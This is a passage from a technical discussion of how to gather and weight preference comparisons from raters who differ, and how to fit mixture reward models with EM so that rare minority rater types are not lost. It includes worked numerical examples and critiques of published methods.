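The block should concentrate on comparisons that separate the types, since most comparisons probably don't. Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into four cultural groups by the typical values of their countries. In most of the data sets they examined, about 10% of the items would be judged unsafe by exactly one group. Reliable sorting takes 14 separating comparisons in the running example. If two rater types also differed on only one comparison in ten, a rater would have to answer about 140 random comparisons to include 14 that separate the types. With a well-chosen block, 14 would be enough. But the developer has to guess in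 advance how the types differ, and a block about religion won't reveal a minority that differs from everyone else over the length of answers.

The responses matter as much as the prompts. Developers usually draw several responses independently from one or more language models, and the responses tend to express similar values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 60% to 80% of sets of four responses contained none that favoured traditional values. The same range of sets contained none that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Raters who wanted a response of either kind could not choose one when the set didn't include it.

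To fix this, they asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded response from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on choices from these sets beat the original model on the intended values about 70% to 90% of the time, up from roughly half the time before. GPT-4o made the choices, so the experiment shows that such preferences can be learned from these responses, but not that real raters would express them.

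Varied responses can also change the pooled model's Borda ranking, which depends on which responses raters see. It would be safer to leave the common block out of that model's data.

Language models can also help choose the questions, though not very well so far. Saakyan and colleagues trained a small model to distinguish items that only one cultural group found unsafe from items that every group found safe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every item. The model learned from items that diverse raters had already labelled, so it may miss kinds of disagreement that nobody has recorded.

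### Repeats, abstentions and larger choices

Repeated questions help distinguish stable dissent from random answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. In the paper's example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

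They also estimate that measuring one rater's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. At a 5% to 8% repeat rate, each rater would have to answer roughly 190 to 400 items, far more than most raters do. Even with 20 repeats, it is hard to tell an individual's type in the running example, because a majority or opposed rater would contradict themselves 6.4 times on average and a coin-flipper 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 2 each. A few repeats from everyone are therefore more useful for estimating how much random answering there is overall. A developer shouldn't use many, because each one replaces a new comparison, which usually reveals more about a rater's type.

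Letting raters abstain loses some answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in a range of scenarios, and 7% of their 23,000 answers were neutral. The loss is probably smaller than it looks, because many of those answers would otherwise have been nearly random. But a developer would struggle to recognise the extra 2% of neutral answers that a small group of indifferent raters might add to that 7%.

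Showing raters three or more responses at a time helps identify types even when each rater answers only once, but it gives raters more to read. PRISM showed up to four responses in its opening turns and instructed the models to stay within 50 words, partly to limit fatigue. But when all the responses are short, the data can't reveal a minority of raters who prefer long ones.

### Oversampling the minority

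If a developer can recognise minority raters, the most direct remedy is to collect a larger share of labels from them than their share of the population. Raising the minority's share of 10,000 labels from 1% to 30% gives 3,000 minority labels instead of 100. By the earlier rule of 246 minority answers per feature, that is enough for a minority reward model with about 12 features.

The pooled data no longer represent the population, so the developer has to weight them. If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population and a share $s_k$ of the $n$ labels, each of its labels gets the weight

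$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{s_k}.$$

Here a minority label gets a weight of $0.01/0.30 = 0.033$ and a majority label gets $0.99/0.70 = 1.414$. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight restores the pooled chance of picking A to 0.794, compared with 0.62 without weights.

Unequal weights make the population average less precise. The effective sample size is the number of labels from a simple random sample that would give about the same precision:

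$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{\sum_k \pi_k^2/s_k} = \frac{10{,}000}{0.99^2/0.70 + 0.01^2/0.30} \approx 7{,}140.$$

| Minority share of labels | Minority labels | 95% interval for the minority | Effective sample for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | ±0.078 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 500 | ±0.035 | 9,670 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±0.025 | 9,170 |
| 30% | 3,000 | ±0.014 | 7,140 |
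| 50% | 5,000 | ±0.011 | 5,100 |

Modest oversampling is worthwhile because raising the minority type's share of the sample from 1% to 10% gives ten times as many minority labels and reduces the effective sample size for the population average by only 8%.

The running example has only 100 minority raters, so each would have to supply 30 of the 3,000 labels. If people within the type differ from one another, 30 answers from one person give less information about the type than one answer each from 30 people.

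Simulated raters are a poor substitute for real ones. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. GPT-4o reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual judgements much less accurately than the participants' own earlier judgements did, and the simulated participants were far more alike than the real ones.

### Screening for rare raters

A developer usually doesn't know which raters belong to the minority and might begin with a screening question. Suppose the question flags 90% of minority raters and 2% of majority raters. Among 10,000 raters, it flags 90 of the 100 in the minority and 198 of the 9,900 in the majority, so only $90/288 \approx 31\%$ of the flagged raters belong to the minority.

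Suppose the developer then treats these 288 people as the minority and fits a reward model to their choices. If the question's errors are unrelated to the choice between A and B, the group picks A with probability $0.31 \times 0.2 + 0.69 \times 0.8 = 0.61$. The model would therefore score A above B, as the majority does, even though the real minority usually picks B.

Catching more of the minority raters hardly helps. Even a question that caught all 100 would give a flagged group that was only 34% minority. Reducing false flags matters much more, and their rate must fall below 0.9% before minority raters make up half of the flagged group. A second question with the same error rates would leave 81 minority raters and about four majority raters, but only if its errors were independent of the first question's. A majority rater who shares the minority's view on the topic will probably give the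 minority's answer to both questions.

Even so, an inaccurate screen is very useful if the developer follows it with comparisons. The odds that a flagged rater belongs to the minority are 1 to 2.2, compared with 1 to 99 for an unscreened rater, so a net lead of one minority answer, instead of four, is enough to make "minority" the better guess. The developer can also calculate population weights without an accurate screen, using the number of flagged and unflagged people available and the number of labels each group supplied.

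Screening also saves money. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 a person. Recruiting 246 minority raters without screening would mean paying 24,600 people, or about £258,000. At the same wage, asking 27,300 people a one-minute screening question would cost about £4,100, and giving the full task to the 790 people flagged would cost another £8,300. Some groups are hard to recruit at any price. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted evaluators in five countries for *PLURAL*, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

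### Choosing raters and questions adaptively

The developer can use the comparisons to screen raters. Suppose all 10,000 raters answer three comparisons, and the developer gives ten more to anyone who chose the less popular response at least twice. About 90 minority raters and 1,030 majority raters would continue. The study would take about 41,000 answers, compared with 130,000 if everyone answered all thirteen. Any later analysis must include the first three answers, because they determined who continued.

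Developers already choose comparisons adaptively, as Liu and colleagues note, but usually to improve a single reward model. An algorithm with that goal tends to pick comparisons whose outcome it can't predict. With a pooled chance of 0.794, the comparison between A and B looks fairly predictable, so the algorithm might skip it even though the two types strongly disagree on it.

Choosing raters adaptively risks creating a feedback loop. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes a system that asks productive contributors more often, becomes more useful to them and so gets even more data from them. The slides propose stratified sampling instead, with a minimum number of answers from each group and adaptive selection only within groups. This takes more answers to reach the same overall accuracy. It also requires the developer to know the groups, so a hidden type would again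 require a screen.

### Demographic labels as stand-ins

Age, gender, ethnicity and country are weak evidence of a person's values, though developers often use them to diversify a pool of raters because they are easy to record. Saakyan and colleagues modelled each safety rating as the sum of an average, an effect for the item, an effect for the rater and noise. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model reduced the variance between raters by 5.3% on average across eight data sets. The reduction was 2.7% for PRISM and 7.4% for DICES-990, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Adding cultural region instead of these traits reduced the variance by 5.1% on average.

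These percentages describe how severe raters are overall. An opposed minority could rate some items worse than the majority does and others better, and still have the same average severity. The model would then treat the disagreement as noise, even if demographics predicted it.

Other studies looked at the labels themselves and also found mostly weak links to rater characteristics. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), political ideology had one of the stronger associations with hate-speech labels but accounted for only about 3% of their variation. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak demographic signal in DICES, even with 48 combinations of characteristics, but a stronger one in ratings of toxicity and of conversations between doctors and patients. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ratings of single items, so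 it may not apply exactly to comparisons between responses.

Suppose a demographic group makes up 10% of raters and contains half of the 1% minority, a much stronger link than most of these. Only 5% of the group would then belong to the minority. Oversampling the group would bring in more minority raters, but a reward model fitted to the group would represent the other 95%.

Demographic balance still matters for other reasons. In a simulation with PRISM's US participants, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had random groups of 100 people choose a language model for everyone. Non-white participants were worse off when all 100 were white than when the 100 came from the representative sample.

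### What existing data sets could supply

Several data sets now link answers to raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment, in which raters from five countries choose among four responses. They also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, each of whom answered 20 prompts from a shared set of 60. For *Rushes* (2026), Xu, Leandro and colleagues collected choices from people playing interactive stories. D3, which Saakyan and colleagues include in their review, has ratings of offensive language, and *PluriHarms* (2026) has ratings of how harmful prompts are.

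The last column shows how many raters in the data set would belong to a type that makes up 1% of the population, if the type were equally common in both.

| Data set | Raters | Answers per rater | Who took part | Raters from a 1% type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | UK and US samples matched to the census, plus 33 country studies | 15 |
| PRISM-X | 530 | 128 (mean) | PRISM raters who returned | 5 |
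| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | Hired raters in five countries, with a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 36 |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | 20 | Nationally representative samples | 150 |
| Rushes | 8,167 | 5 (mean) | Players of six story games | 82 |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 430 (mean) | Raters in the US and India | 1 |
| D3 | 4,300 | 36 (mean) | Raters balanced by age and gender within cultural regions | 43 |
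| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 | Raters in the US | 1 |

DICES-990 has plenty of answers from each rater, but it has a 30% chance of including no one from a type that makes up 1% of the rater population. Rushes has many raters, but most gave too few answers to reveal their type. Community Alignment is a better compromise. Its 36 minority raters would supply about 2,400 choices, nearly enough to train a reward model with ten features if a developer could identify those raters. It also has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, but a group of ten has a 90% chance of containing no minority rater.

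The five-country survey comes closest to the design needed for a rare type. About 50 minority respondents would have answered each prompt, so even a developer who knew exactly who they were could estimate their split on a two-way choice only to within ±0.11.

The last column may also be too optimistic. PRISM's raters are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English, so a type that is common elsewhere might be missing. General surveys reach more people. Agarwal and colleagues started from one with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, enough to include about 1,570 people of a 1% type. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents into about 500,000 comparisons. Nobody made the choices in these comparisons, so they can't reveal preferences that the survey didn't ask about. But such a survey could help a developer estimate the minority's share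 and write a screening question.

### Quality control that removes the minority

A developer can recruit minority raters and still delete their answers as errors, because a common quality check drops raters who disagree too often with the majority. The table applies this check to 20 comparisons from the running example and contrasts it with a check that drops raters who often contradict their own earlier answers.

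| Rule for dropping a rater | Majority raters dropped | Opposed minority raters dropped | Coin-flippers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority on fewer than 10 of 20 comparisons | 0.06% | 99.7% | 41% |
| Contradicts themselves on at least 9 of 20 repeats | 16% | 16% | 75% |

Filtering out raters who disagree with others removes almost the entire minority and keeps most of the people who answer at random. Filtering out inconsistent raters drops one in six careful raters, but it treats the majority and the minority alike.

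Some statistical models build in the first approach. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) use the reliability multiplier described earlier, but allow it to be negative for raters with certain characteristics, which they interpret as a sign of non-expert or adversarial behaviour. A minority whose preferences are exactly opposite to the majority's would fit this model perfectly with a multiplier of −1, and the model would treat the minority's values as mistakes.

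Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This result seems to favour strict filtering. Both figures come from PluriHarms, which has 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts by 100 people, according to *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026).

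Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure probably adds the two, although removing the less consistent half flips only 11% of labels. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall mean by about half as much.

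Their measure of inconsistency also differs from the check in the table, because PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice. It is the variance of a rater's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's ratings. Someone who thinks most privacy prompts are harmless and a few are very harmful would score as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings a month later. Raters who scored as more inconsistent also tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65 with average harm rating), so removing them could remove a point of view along with any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

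They do recommend reviewing flagged raters before excluding them, and written reasons for the raters' choices would make that review easier. A minority rater can usually say why they preferred an unpopular response, while someone who clicked at random would have to invent a reason. Community Alignment's raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

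## Fitting a mixture of reward models

With linked comparisons, a developer can look for hidden rater types by fitting a finite mixture model, in which each type has its own share of the raters and its own reward model. Fitting the reward models requires knowing each rater's type, but inferring the types requires the reward models. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm therefore starts from a guess and alternates between the two steps.

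### The EM algorithm step by step

Suppose rater $i$ prefers $y^+_{ij}$ to $y^-_{ij}$ in comparison $j$. If the rater belongs to type $k$, the probability of all the rater's choices together is

$$L_{ik} = \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(y^+_{ij}) - r_k(y^-_{ij})\big).$$

The types are hidden, so the log-likelihood of the whole data set averages over them:

$$\ell = \sum_i \ln \sum_k \pi_k L_{ik}.$$

EM maximises $\ell$ as follows.

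1. Choose starting values for the shares $\pi_k$ and the reward models $r_k$.
2. For each rater, compute the posterior probability of each type by Bayes' rule:
$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k L_{ik}}{\sum_m \pi_m L_{im}}.$$
3. Refit each reward model to everybody's comparisons, with rater $i$'s comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. This means minimising
$$-\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \ln \sigma\big(r_k(y^+_{ij}) - r_k(y^-_{ij})\big).$$
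4. Set each share to the average posterior probability, $\pi_k = \frac1N \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $\ell$ stops rising.

No round can lower $\ell$. By Jensen's inequality, $\sum_i\sum_k \gamma_{ik} \ln(\pi_k L_{ik}/\gamma_{ik})$ is at most $\ell$, and it equals $\ell$ right after step 2. Steps 3 and 4 raise this lower bound as far as possible, so $\ell$ rises at least as much.

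In the running example, suppose each rater answers three comparisons, and let A be the majority's favourite in each. The table gives the expected number of raters with each count of B answers, and the posterior probability calculated from the true shares and preferences.

| B answers out of three | Majority raters | Minority raters | Posterior probability of minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,069 | 1 | 0.02% |
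| 1 | 3,802 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 950 | 38 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 79 | 51 | 39% |

No rater is more likely than not to be in the minority. Even so, the posterior probabilities of being in the minority add up to 100 raters, the correct minority size, and the weighted refit gives the minority the correct 0.2 chance of picking A. So if the observed frequencies matched the expected ones, EM started at the true values would stay there.

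### From latent class logit to neural networks

Economists have long fitted this model, which they call latent class logit. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) traces it to a 2003 paper by William Greene and David Hensher, who offered it as an alternative to mixed logit, in which tastes vary continuously from person to person.

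When the reward is linear in a few features, step 3 is a weighted logistic regression. This problem is convex and takes seconds to solve, so it is practical to run hundreds of rounds from many starting points. With a neural network for each type, step 3 is a full training run, which usually stops before reaching the minimum. In that case, $\ell$ is guaranteed not to fall only if each training run improves the weighted loss.

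In EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues use a separate language model for each type. Step 3 becomes DPO with weighted comparisons, and a response's reward for a given type depends on how much more probable that type's model makes the response than the original model does. They ran five rounds with Mistral 7B. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and memory grows in proportion to the number of types.

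Five rounds may be enough when raters answer many comparisons, but EM is very slow when they answer few. Suppose a developer estimates only the minority share and each type's chance of picking A. Near the true values, the error shrinks at a rate that depends on how much information is lost by not seeing the types. With three comparisons per rater, each round removes about 0.5% of the remaining error in the slowest direction, so halving it takes about 140 rounds, or 35 hours at 15 minutes a round. With ten comparisons per rater, each round removes about 40% of that error.

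Slow progress also makes it hard to know when to stop. The fit looks finished when the estimated share changes by less than 0.0001 in a round, but if each round removes only 0.5% of the remaining error, the estimate could still be off by 0.02, twice the minority's true share.

Training takes less computation if most of the network stays fixed and only a small part is fitted for each type. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first train a shared encoder on robot movements without preference labels, then freeze it and fit a small reward network for each group of users. If the part for each type is a single linear layer, step 3 is logistic regression again.

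### Hard and soft assignment

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses a version of EM with hard assignment. It assigns each rater to the type $k$ with the largest $L_{ik}$, then refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it. EM-DPO uses soft assignment, which divides each rater among the types. The assignment rule in MaxMin-RLHF also leaves out the shares $\pi_k$, which makes no difference when the types are equally common but is a serious problem when one is rare.

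With three comparisons per rater, assigning raters by likelihood alone puts everyone who gave two or three B answers in the minority cluster, even if the reward models start at their true values. The cluster then contains about 1,030 majority raters and 90 minority raters, which makes it 92% majority. It also includes 11% of all raters, when the true minority share is 1%.

Refitting the reward models makes the mistake hard to see. Members of this cluster picked A in only 29% of their answers, because the algorithm put them there for mostly picking B, so the new reward model appears to describe a real opposed type. The other cluster's fitted chance of picking A rises from 0.80 to 0.86. With these values, the next assignment is the same as the last, and the algorithm stops. But on a new comparison, the supposed minority would pick A 75% of the time. A developer could discover this by setting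 aside some of each rater's answers before fitting and testing the fitted models on them.

Hard assignment still fails when it accounts for each type's share of raters. Three comparisons are never enough to make "minority" the more probable type, so the minority cluster would be empty. Soft assignment avoids both outcomes by counting each uncertain rater partly toward each type. With enough comparisons per rater, the two methods agree because nearly every posterior probability is close to zero or one.

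Hard assignment by likelihood remains common. Shashidhar and colleagues use it, following Park and colleagues. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to emotional-support conversations, assigning each user to whichever of two language models, "majority" or "minority", better predicts the user's dialogues. This rule does not ensure that the minority cluster is small or that it excludes majority users.

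Kim and colleagues use a compromise that they call leaky EM. Each user belongs to one cluster, but also counts with a small weight $\nu$ in the refit of every other cluster. The leak is meant to stop a cluster with few users from overfitting and distorting the next assignment, and they prove that the procedure steadily improves a single objective if the shares stay fixed. But even a tiny leak is too much for a rare type with opposed preferences. Suppose that the 100 minority raters have been sorted perfectly and $\nu = 0.01$. The 9,900 majority raters then count as 99 people in the minority's refit, and the fitted chance of picking A is 0.50, so the minority appears to have no preference. To keep the error within 0.05, $\nu$ would have to be below about 0.0009.

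### How a fit goes wrong

Soft assignment can also miss the minority, and the starting shares are one common reason. EM-DPO's published algorithm starts every share at $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of types. The fits in the next table start from the true preferences but equal shares, and use three comparisons per rater and exact expected frequencies.

| Round | Share of second type | Second type's chance of A | First type's chance of A |
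|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 17.6% | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 16.8% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| True values | 1% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

After one round, the algorithm has assigned so many majority raters to the second type that the type's predicted answers are almost random, and by the fifth round they mildly agree with the majority. The likelihood is still highest at the true values, but the algorithm may need hundreds of rounds to reach them. A developer who stopped after five would report two types that both prefer A, one more strongly than the other. With ten comparisons per rater, the first update already lowers the share to 3.5%.

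Starting every type from the same reward model is even worse. If the shares are also equal, every posterior probability is $1/K$, every refit gives the same model, and the types can separate only through randomness in training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from k-means clustering, which groups raters to minimise their total squared distance from their group's centre. But k-means tends to miss a rare type. Splitting a normally distributed majority in half removes 64% of its variance in the direction of the split. Separating a 1% minority instead reduces the total squared distance by more only if the minority is about eight standard deviations from the majority's centre.

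A two-type model may achieve a higher likelihood by splitting the majority than by isolating the minority. With ten comparisons from each of 10,000 raters, a two-type model that describes the 1% minority correctly has an expected log-likelihood about 327 higher than a one-type model. Suppose instead that there is no minority, but half the raters pick A with probability 0.88 and the other half with probability 0.72. Modelling that difference raises the expected log-likelihood by about 305. If a population had both a minority and a slightly wider division within the majority, a two-type model would probably fit the division instead of the minority. The signs of this are that both types have large shares and their reward models score the same response higher on nearly every comparison. Allowing a third type may help, but it requires deciding how many types to fit.

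A type can also collapse onto a few raters, because a large network can memorise one person's answers and give them a probability close to one. If an ordinary majority rater answers A eight times and B twice, the true majority model gives those ten answers a probability of 0.0067, so a type that has memorised them fits 149 times better. Even if that type's share is only 1%, the posterior probability that the rater belongs to it is 60%. A collapsed type has a tiny share and extreme predictions, and it predicts its members' held-out answers no better than the majority's model does.

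Any of these results may be a local optimum, where no small change raises the likelihood but a very different fit would have a higher one. The usual sign is that runs from different starting points end with different likelihoods and assign different raters to the smallest type.

### Better starts and priors on shares

The standard remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. A rare type requires many runs. If each run builds its second type from one randomly chosen rater, the developer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance that at least one starts from a minority rater. That is manageable with linear reward models, but with five 15-minute rounds per run, it would take about 16 days. The fit with the highest likelihood might still be one that splits the majority into two types.

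It is more efficient to begin with raters whom the pooled reward model predicts badly, since that model is almost the majority's model. In the running example with ten comparisons, about nine in ten of the raters who pick B at least seven times belong to the minority. A developer could fit the second type to these raters and start its share at 1%. The same method would find careless raters if they outnumbered minority raters, so it matters whether the chosen raters agree with one another on comparisons not used to choose them.

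Chidambaram and colleagues suggest demographics or a language model's judgement as other sources of starting values. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar idea within EM itself to decide which of several data sets resemble a target. A language model picks the best match from each of several small groups of data sets. The method turns these choices into a prior probability for each data set, which EM then combines with the data. A developer could do the same with raters' written reasons for their choices, replacing the common share $\pi_k$ in step 2 with a separate prior for each rater. The language model's mistakes would matter most for raters with few answers. Three comparisons can change the odds by a factor of at most 64, so they could not correct the mistake if the model gave a minority rater prior odds of 1 to 1,000 of being in the minority.

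A prior on the share is another option. If the developer expects a minority share of $\pi_0$ and treats that belief as worth $n_0$ extra raters, step 4 becomes

$$\pi = \frac{n_0 \pi_0 + \sum_i \gamma_i}{n_0 + N},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the probability that rater $i$ belongs to the minority. A mild prior can't undo a bad start, though. In the table above, the first round assigns 1,760 raters' worth of probability to the second type. Keeping its share at 2% after that round would take a prior worth 156,000 raters, more than fifteen times the actual data.

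If a survey or screening question gives a good estimate of the minority's share of raters, fixing the share at that estimate for the early rounds of EM works better than estimating it from the start. With three comparisons per rater and the share fixed at its true value of 1%, EM halves its error about every four rounds near the true values, compared with every 140 when it also has to estimate the share. A wrong share will bias the minority's estimated preferences, so the developer should try several values and let EM estimate the share once the fit has settled.

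### Weights that depend on the prompt

The methods so far give each type the same share on every prompt. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the shares vary:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and a small network called a router outputs the weights $f_k(x)$. Each $r_k$ is a linear layer, or head, on a frozen reward model with three billion parameters. MiCRo fits the heads and router jointly by gradient descent on anonymous comparisons, so it never multiplies together the probabilities of one rater's answers.

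This design can separate preferences if different ones dominate on different prompts, for example if one head learns from coding questions and another from requests for stories. It helps much less with hidden rater types. When a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, the minority's share is the same on every prompt, so the router can't use the prompt to distinguish rater types. If raters write their own prompts, those prompts could carry some information about who wrote them.

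MiCRo's training loss is also poorly suited to rare types. To stop one head from dominating, Shen and colleagues add a penalty, $0.5\sum_k f_k \ln f_k$, which is lowest when all the weights are equal. In the running example, with two heads fixed at the true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty would raise the minority head's weight from 1% to 29%. If the heads are trained too, the loss on that comparison is lowest when the weights are equal and the two heads' probabilities average 0.794, as they would with two copies of the pooled model.

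Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on attributes of responses, not types of rater. They used HelpSteer2, in which raters score responses on five attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR, which has nine criteria such as clarity and humour. They turned the scores on each attribute into comparisons, then mixed the comparisons without attribute labels. The rarest attribute supplied about 9% of the training comparisons in each data set.

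The heads did specialise. On RPR, one head agreed with 100% of the clarity comparisons and 35% of the storytelling comparisons, while another agreed with 28% and 88%. The best head for each attribute averaged 0.921, compared with 0.659 for a single reward model. But the best of the ten heads was chosen on the test data, which favours the method. Prompt-dependent weights added little here. Shen and colleagues report that the best heads of a mixture with fixed weights came within 5.5% of MiCRo's on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2.

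In a second stage, they retrain the router to choose heads from a written description of what the user wants, using 50 labelled comparisons per attribute. For each comparison, the router's target is

$$\omega_k \propto f_k\, e^{-\ell_k/\tau},$$

where $\ell_k$ is head $k$'s loss on that comparison and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best head. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, so in practice nearly all the weight goes to one head. The table shows average accuracy across attributes.

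| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RPR, trained on HelpSteer2 | RPR, trained on preference-700K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0.763 | 0.659 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| MiCRo | 0.783 | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.811 |

MiCRo's 16-point gain on RPR is over a single reward model trained on RPR's own comparisons, which did worse than the same model trained on other data. MiCRo beats a single model trained on preference-700K, a large collection of comparisons from many sources, by one point. The fixed-weight mixture has identical scores on all nine criteria in the second and third columns, even though the training data differ, so one set is probably a copying error.

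An earlier experiment without rater identifiers had mixed results. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures. One supplied 40% of the answers and liked iced coffee, and the other supplied 60% and liked hot coffee. A model that assumed a single rater learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. A two-rater model recovered both preferences from the anonymous comparisons, which was possible because the two were not exact mirror images. The same approach failed on language models that preferred short or long sentences.

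### Clustering tests with known groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their hard-assignment method on 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups, with GPT-4 making the choices. On all three data sets, every user was in the correct cluster after the fourth round. But an even split is the only case in which leaving out the groups' shares does no harm. They used the ratios of up to 10 to 1 described earlier to test only the single reward model, not the clustering.

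Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on unequal groups. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national poll results, to simulate 1,500 users from four countries. For each of a user's 32 questions, the simulation drew the preferred answer from their country's poll results and picked the rejected answer at random from the other options. The table shows accuracy for each country, using whichever fitted model suited that country best.

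| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| K-means clustering | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| One model for all users | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| True countries known | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 |

EM-DPO did 2.9 points better than a single model for Britain, the smallest group, but 1.7 points worse for Indonesia. If each figure comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the experiment's settings, its standard error is about 2.8 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Even knowing the true countries barely helped, which suggests that the four countries' answers were too similar to test clustering well.

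EM-DPO did have clearly higher reward margins, even compared with models trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that EM found structure within countries. But the simulation draws every answer independently from the national results, so users from one country don't differ in any lasting way. A more likely explanation is that five rounds of training made the models more confident.

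Neither experiment tests a type nearly as rare as 1%. Britain's 15% amounted to 225 users and 7,200 comparisons, while a 1% type would have had 15 users and 480 comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues also chose the number of types using validation data from every country, which a developer looking for an unknown minority wouldn't have.

Newer work uses more realistic data, but none of the 2026 experiments described here shows that a method can recover an unlabelled type as rare as 1%. Zhao and colleagues' PAFO method is designed for minority users, but it is given the group labels during training. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM's users into groups of very unequal size and reports an average accuracy of 65.2% when every group counts equally, with similar results for large and small groups. But the method formed those groups itself, so the result doesn't show that the small ones are real types.

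Shashidhar and colleagues used real raters, the workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts for an earlier OpenAI study. They learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each of 21 workers, divided the workers into two clusters and trained a reward model for each cluster. The two models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for a single model and 50% for a coin flip. The clusters may be noise, because the strongest similarities they point out between workers were 0.45 and −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 21 random lists of the same length would usually include several pairs above 0.5 or below −0.5. If a rater type makes up 1% of the population, a group of 21 has an 81% chance of including nobody of that type.

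*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) provides a more informative test on real data. Its method describes each user by weights on a few shared reward functions, instead of assigning users to types. The experiment removed the existing preference along one direction from PRISM's comparisons and planted two groups of users with opposite preferences along it. The method recovered the planted preferences at every strength tested. On the unmodified data, individual users' weights did not reliably improve predictions of choices. The planted test makes it less likely that this is because the method can't detect opposed groups. PRISM's users may differ in subtler ways, or too few of them may share any one difference for the method to detect it.

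## Choosing the number of types and checking that a small one is real

A model with two rater types always fits the data at least as well as a model with one, because the second type can be identical to the first. A developer who finds a small second type therefore has to decide whether it improves the fit by more than chance would. Even if it does, the type may consist of careless raters or ordinary raters at one end of a range.

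### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

The usual way to compare a model with a simpler version of itself is the likelihood-ratio test. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the highest log-likelihoods with one and two types, the test statistic is

$$W = 2(\ell_2 - \ell_1).$$

In ordinary problems, when the simpler model is true and the sample is large, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. This result assumes the simpler model corresponds to a single point inside the range of allowed parameter values. Mixtures break this assumption in two ways, as *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains.

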